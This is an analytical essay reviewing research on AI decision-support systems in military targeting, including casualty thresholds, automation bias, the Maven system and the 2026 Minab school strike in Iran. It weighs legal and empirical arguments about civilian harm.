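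Corn and Wald, the general from the Kandahar episode, defend thresholds in an essay written in response to the New York Times and published by JINSA, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America. They argue that a threshold only determines who decides on an attack, so that riskier strikes go to commanders with more experience and resources. It does not determine whether the attack is lawful, since an attack may be disproportionate below the limit or proportionate above it. They add that a commander acting below the limit must still assess proportionality and take precautions.

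They also find it unsurprising that Israel raised its limits for a ground war against 35,000 to 40,000 fighters, because armies delegate more decisions in such wars. They complain that the Times left out the "numerous" attacks that commanders called off, but do not say how many.

Corn and Wald are right about the law, and the policy note is imprecise. Dorsey writes in the note that a strike below the limit may go ahead without additional "steps to ensure the legality of the strike", but the 2009 US instruction leaves every legal obligation in place. In her longer article, she reports Corn's view accurately and shifts the argument to how the number psychologically affects the person who sees it.

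Some of the evidence on that question counts against Corn. By Gersten's account, commanders wanted the limits so that they could overrule cautious lawyers, which is hard to reconcile with the limits being a precaution for civilians. Gersten later helped to run the air war against IS and sometimes needed permission for a limit of 14 or 15. He says that Lloyd Austin, who then led Central Command, told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing…* cites a similar claim that officials almost always approved strikes on high-value targets. Referring strikes to senior officials adds little scrutiny if they always approve them. The Israeli officer who described the limit of 20 added that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

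Referring strikes to senior leaders can work when there is time. A senior official told Human Rights Watch that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Central Command listed 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates and briefed President Bush on them. It struck 20 of them. Planners had already dropped or modified many others.

Groups that work on civilian harm disagreed about the limits, including two RAW partners, Airwars and PAX. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, where Dorsey sits on the executive board, told Defense Daily that civilians fared better when the limit was lower, and he worried about losing the check. Marc Garlasco of PAX thought the limits had served little purpose because nobody compared the estimates with actual deaths. Woods's point complicates Dorsey's objection, because if numbers anchor commanders' judgments, a low limit should protect civilians. Her objection is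 therefore stronger against high limits than against limits in general.

### The psychological evidence

Dorsey expects decision-support systems to cause anchoring as well as automation bias in commanders. Anchoring means that people keep their judgement close to the first number they see, even after new information arrives. She also warns that commanders who rarely make the judgement themselves may lose the skill. These effects are plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. The longer article cites doctors who became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support, and the policy note cites a study of AI-assisted design as evidence for loss of skill.

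These findings may not carry over to commanders. Doctors often learn later whether a patient had cancer, but commanders may never learn how many civilians a strike killed, so they may have had little chance to develop the skill. That would make them more likely to depend on software, but they would also have less expertise to lose.

The most relevant experiment in Dorsey's notes is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security identification task, with advice from either an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The finding supports Dorsey's call for training, and suggests that a short introductory course might do more harm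 than good. But the participants were members of the public, and their task did not involve weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

Dorsey describes no experiment to support the claim that casualty limits anchor commanders. Researchers could easily test it by giving officers the apartment case with a limit of five, a limit of 20 or no limit, and counting how many choose to wait until morning.

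### Judging context and taking responsibility

Dorsey argues both that software cannot judge context and that the law requires a person to do so. The first claim is becoming harder to defend. The policy note says that "deterministic data processing" leaves no room for uncertainty, deception or incomplete intelligence. That fairly describes software that follows fixed rules, but language models work with probabilities, as the longer article acknowledges. Its evidence that they miss subtle meanings comes from models available by 2025. The leading models of 2026 are much better at interpreting ambiguous material and are still improving, so it is unwise to base a legal safeguard on the claim that software will never be able to judge context.

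Even a model that reasons better cannot account for a family that no sensor or informant has reported. It may produce a careful and persuasive assessment from an inaccurate file.

The legal argument holds no matter how good the model is. The proportionality rule applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and they remain responsible for it. They need time and means to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that an army cannot excuse skipped precautions by citing time pressure it created itself.

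Haste contributed to civilian deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, before modern AI. Human Rights Watch found that air strikes planned long in advance mostly did little harm to civilians. But US forces arranged strikes on Iraqi leaders quickly, and a defence department source said that some lacked an adequate estimate of civilian harm. None of these 50 strikes killed its intended target, and four that the researchers examined killed 42 civilians. Haste was not the only problem, because US forces also relied on satellite-phone positions accurate only to within 100 metres.

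### The case for using AI

If software could improve these checks, refusing to use it would also lead to deaths. H. W. Meerveld and colleagues make a broader version of this case in *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023). They complain that the debate has focused on autonomous weapons and neglected what AI could contribute to every step of military decision-making. They want critics to consider human weaknesses as well as machine ones. In the policy note, Dorsey grants that AI can sometimes help protect civilians, but cites Meerveld and colleagues only on speed and efficiency and does not answer their main argument.

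A strike in Mosul shows why that argument deserves an answer. On 17 March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that IS had planted in the building, killing more than 100 civilians. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Defense Daily reports that the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and that the investigating officer concluded the general would have refused if he had known. Software that could detect the civilians from other data might have saved them. If such a tool were reliable and available, the duty to take feasible precautions could require an army to use it.

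This is a good argument for software that finds civilians, but a much weaker one for software that mainly lengthens the list of targets, as reportedly happened in Gaza.

### What Dorsey asks governments to do

In her longer article, Dorsey would let armies keep using AI, but she proposes checkpoints in the targeting cycle at which a person must make a decision. Deliberate pauses would let this person question the software's output, and riskier strikes would get more time. Officers would train by comparing new situations with past cases instead of relying on numerical limits. After a strike, analysts would compare the harm they had predicted with the harm that occurred, and use the difference to improve later estimates.

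This last proposal would help whether or not Dorsey is right about the psychology, but the Pentagon has resisted a similar idea. It told Defense Daily that producing statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduces civilian casualties was generally not practical. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA, who co-wrote a paper on using AI to reduce civilian harm, replied that it was both practical and necessary, because predictions and outcomes differ.

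The comparison would also need better counts of the dead. The annual US report, Department of War (2026), includes only cases in which officials judge that civilian casualties "more likely than not" occurred. Garlasco says US forces stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. If analysts compared their predictions with an undercount, the predictions would look too high, and the analysts might then make their estimates less cautious.

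Dorsey also addresses earlier stages in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025), written with Zena Assaad of the Australian National University's engineering school. Assaad and Dorsey want developers to identify legal obligations when they first plan a system, build models whose reasoning others can audit, and keep testing them after deployment. They concede that Lavender and the Gospel might pass the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons, because the main problem is how an army uses them. They suggest repeating the review whenever a system's purpose changes, as when the Pentagon's Project Maven moved from analysing video to targeting. Their aim of building legality into the software is in tension with their doubt that engineers can build in safeguards for proportionality at all.

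Dorsey wrote the policy note for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023, but it does not represent the Commission's views. She repeats the call for the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to discuss decision support, and adds the Commission as another forum for these talks. She also made a submission to the UN with Bo and two other scholars, Bode and Schwarz, after the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024.

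The UN has since taken up the broader subject, with a report from the Secretary-General in June 2025 and a second resolution that December, which led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for those exchanges, Human Rights Watch cites Dorsey's longer article on the erosion of human judgement but asks for much more than she does. It calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states have put safeguards in place, including meaningful human control.

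## The US strikes on Iran and the Minab school bombing

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence points strongly to the United States, whose commanders had planned the opening attack with the help of AI decision-support systems. Dorsey has written three posts about the war, each with a different co-author from outside RAW. The posts are legal arguments based on press reports and official statements, and two appeared on Opinio Juris.

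### The Maven Smart System

The main US targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, informants' reports and other data in one program, where staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. It can also suggest targets, rank them, and recommend munitions and fuel loads.

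Maven also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Albergotti says Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, say Maven also uses xAI's Grok, and cite reports that Grok generated 2,000 of the first 5,000 or so targets in Iran. That would be a much larger role than summarising documents, but they do not explain whether "generated" means that Grok found new sites or wrote up files on known ones.

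In early 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Maven's image recognition had helped identify targets for US strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly linked the software to individual strikes. People on the ground reported up to three civilian deaths in those strikes, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. AI has improved a great deal since then, and these figures measure how well Maven recognized objects in images, whereas the reported problem in Minab was an old database entry.

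### The school and the death toll

The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show the school building inside the compound's wall in 2013 and behind its own wall by late 2016. The school had a public website. Boys and girls studied there on separate floors, although many reports call it a girls' school.

President Trump said on 7 March that the attack was "done by Iran". The next day, according to ProPublica, the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, striking next to the school. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

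Death tolls range from 156 to about 180. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. Woodcock and Dorsey give at least 157 dead, including 120 children and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. Several earlier counts were higher. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and Sara Hossein, chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, told the UN that more than 168 people had died (UN News, 2026). Iranian officials' figure of more than 175 was still in circulation in July. The lower counts are probably the most reliable, because they break down the dead by group and because forensic teams spent months identifying remains.

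### What investigators have found

Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that more than two dozen senators asked the Pentagon on 13 July for the findings of its investigation and wanted an answer within a week. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified in May that it was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

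The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises CNN's reporting that an outside general had sent findings to Central Command in April. An official said more work was needed because the mistakes went back years. By early July, commanders had still not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when such a review undercut Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities.

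The main official finding since July came on 17 September, when the UN's fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the Minab school and a sports facility in Lamerd, and that both attacks were war crimes (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The investigators concluded that US forces had acted recklessly (Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026).

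Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The mission ruled out a stray missile because the building was the intended point of impact, but the crime it named was launching an indiscriminate attack. That finding would fit even if planners thought the building was military, provided they ignored a serious risk that it was not. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also lower than a criminal court would require.

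### Woodcock and Dorsey's argument

Asser Institute researcher Taylor Woodcock and Dorsey published their post in July. They think the public debate has focused too narrowly on whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target, and they start their own argument with the data.

US targeting staff rely on the Modernized Integrated Database, a catalogue of sites maintained by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Citing the New York Times, Bloomberg and a Sky documentary, Woodcock and Dorsey say that people with access to the database knew its information on Minab was out of date, and that someone had reportedly questioned the school's classification years before. A former agency analyst says in the documentary that staff were supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years but left records untouched for much longer. The analyst adds that the agency had fully developed only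 a small fraction of its hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that its leaders accepted this. The details about years of neglect rest largely on this one person's account, and Woodcock and Dorsey add the caveats "if accurate" and "if substantiated".

They then argue that AI did not necessarily create the error but sped up the strike based on it, along with strikes on thousands of other targets. This is an inference. Reporters have established that US forces used Maven in the campaign, but no public record shows what the software did with this target.

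Speed also left less time to verify targets. Bo and Dorsey described haste and automation bias in Gaza, and Woodcock and Dorsey add that polished interfaces hide where information came from and how old it is. They argue that the delays armies try to remove are useful, because people use them to doubt, check and think about the law. This is a general argument about how people work with such systems, and nobody has published how long anyone spent checking the Minab target.

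The legal conclusion depends on what commanders knew. Woodcock and Dorsey write that if commanders knew or should have known that the entry was unreliable, the strike was arguably reckless rather than a genuine accident. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* similarly called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. But if an analyst had doubts, that does not show that the commander heard them.

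CNN's reporting could fill that gap. Its sources said senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If so, the legal case is stronger, but the software looks less important. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that fast systems hide bad data from the people who approve strikes, but in CNN's account the commanders had been warned about it.

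Woodcock and Dorsey also fear that the law will loosen. Courts and lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have done, so if every commander works at this pace, a hurried check may start to look reasonable.

### Whether the strike needed AI

Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame human analysts. They say AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. A fixed compound like the one in Minab, they say, would come from a list that Central Command has built over decades and that military lawyers review. People would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

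The sources were anonymous, and much of this describes normal practice rather than what happened in Minab, but it fits the later reports of a neglected database. US forces have also made deadly mistakes without such software. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) begins with one, a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

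More automation might even have saved the children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and says an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag such conflicts for a person to review. Albergotti adds that an ordinary internet search could have been enough.

The United States would therefore probably have hit the school without AI if it had attacked the same list of targets on the same day. It is less clear that it could have attacked such a long list without AI. O'Connor reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. With slower planning tools, commanders might have left the school for later, or someone might have had time to look at it. Commanders might also have kept the number of targets up by checking less. Bloomberg reported in September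 that Trump's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for compiling targets, so some of the haste came from the president.

Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, concluded that US forces could also have reassessed the target later that day, after the first media reports and before further strikes. Much of what is still unknown should be in the Pentagon's records, including when the building was added to the target list, whether Maven recommended it and who reviewed it.

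In March Admiral Cooper defended the technology, saying that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react, and that humans make the final decisions. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Cooper insisted humans had approved the strike. Woodcock and Dorsey would not dispute that a person approved it, but they question how much that person could check.

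### How fast the targets came

The three posts Dorsey co-wrote differ on how quickly the US military was generating targets. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), written with Moffett, says that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 an hour. Two months later, Dorsey and Woodcock described up to 1,000 an hour as a future ambition. In August, *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, put the rate in Iran at roughly 1,000 a day.

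The daily figure fits the opening of the war best. Woodcock and Dorsey cite press reports of 5,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of 1,250 a day. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At 1,000 an hour, the software would have produced 13,000 targets in 13 hours. It may be able to work at that rate for a short time, but the number of targets it can list differs from the number that forces strike.

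Five thousand targets in 96 hours is an average of one every 69 seconds, but teams working in parallel could have spent much longer on each. A hundred teams, for example, would have had almost two hours per target. Analysts had also prepared many of the targets long before, which saves time safely only if the information is still correct.

The 5,000 figure is uncertain. The US military said it had struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, which would leave only 1,000 for the ten days after the initial rush. The 5,000 figure may include Israeli strikes.

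By July, speed no longer limited the strikes. According to sources cited by Axios, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### Warification

Dorsey and Moffett coined "warification" for the process by which people come to treat activities, places and technologies outside traditional warfare as legitimate parts of it. In this process, parties to a war stretch their interpretation of the law so that more things count as targets. Dorsey and Moffett distinguish warification from "lawfare", the use of law for military or strategic ends.

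Warification means that the categories of things an army considers targets grow. An army could double its strikes without any such change, by finding twice as many missile launchers. Dorsey and Moffett give the examples of a vehicle whose movements software marks as anomalous, and a building that houses both civilians and suspected fighters. A strike can then be precise, in that it hits what the attacker aimed at, whether or not the attacker should have aimed there.

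Minab is a poor example of this. The reported error was misidentifying the building, and as far as anyone knows, no US official argued that the law permits attacks on schools. Lavender is a better example, because it reportedly treated habits such as changing phones as signs of militancy. Dorsey and Moffett also mention US attacks on drug traffickers at sea, which show that governments can widen the category of targets without AI.

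The idea would be easier to test with a full list of what US forces struck. The White House figures include more than 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air defence and 1,450 industrial targets, together less than two-fifths of the total. If researchers could classify the rest and compare them with targets from earlier wars, they could see whether the categories had grown.

Dorsey and Moffett are less convincing when they dismiss AI models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat language without understanding, a description that no longer fits the best models of 2026.

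### Company red lines and proof before deployment

Sarah Shoker, a fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team. She and Dorsey discuss the dispute that began in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models. AI companies promote "red lines", uses they refuse to allow, such as fully autonomous weapons. Shoker and Dorsey think these are a very low standard. A company can keep to them and still supply software that helps to choose thousands of targets, because a person approves each one. The Zaporizhzhia drone shows that the rule against autonomous weapons is worth having, but that rule would not have protected the school in Minab.

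Their second complaint is that AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover the laws of war or military decision support. Laws such as Illinois's SB 315 require companies to evaluate catastrophic risks, but these have so far meant risks like cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Most tests also examine the model alone, under calm conditions. Shoker and Dorsey want states to test the whole system, including the data, the screen, the officers, the chain of command and the pace of work.

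Shoker and Dorsey also want to move the burden of proof from critics, who must now show that a system has caused harm, to states, which would have to prove before deployment that people using the system can comply with the law. Companies would supply the necessary information.

This is a sensible demand, but they do not say what result would count as proof. One possible test is to give officers a realistic queue of targets at varying speeds, with some planted errors, including a school in a former military building. A control group should do the same work without AI, because otherwise governments would hold new software to a standard that the old procedure, with its neglected database, might fail.

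Shoker and Dorsey doubt that AI has made war safer for civilians. They cite a count by Airwars, on whose board Dorsey sits, of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. That count cannot show whether AI raised or lowered the toll. They also compare the pace of strikes with the 2003 "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq, which they say led to an average of 300 civilian deaths a day. The Airwars count for Iran averages about 42 a day, so the comparison does not support their argument, though the wars differ too much for it to show that AI saved lives.

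The Pentagon says it is also using AI to protect civilians. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence reports that it developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. In an Army exercise, these reportedly cut the time to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97%. Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified the claim and that a faster check may be no more accurate.

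They are right about accuracy, but they undervalue the time saved. Analysts had let hundreds of thousands of records become outdated, and with the tools they could recheck records about 33 times as fast. The Pentagon should publish how many schools and clinics the tools missed.

Larry Lewis of CNA told O'Connor that armed forces rarely get such features in AI tools because they rarely ask for them. The centre that worked on these features had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. Shoker and Dorsey call this a cut of about two-thirds, but by those numbers it is more than three-quarters. During the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers.
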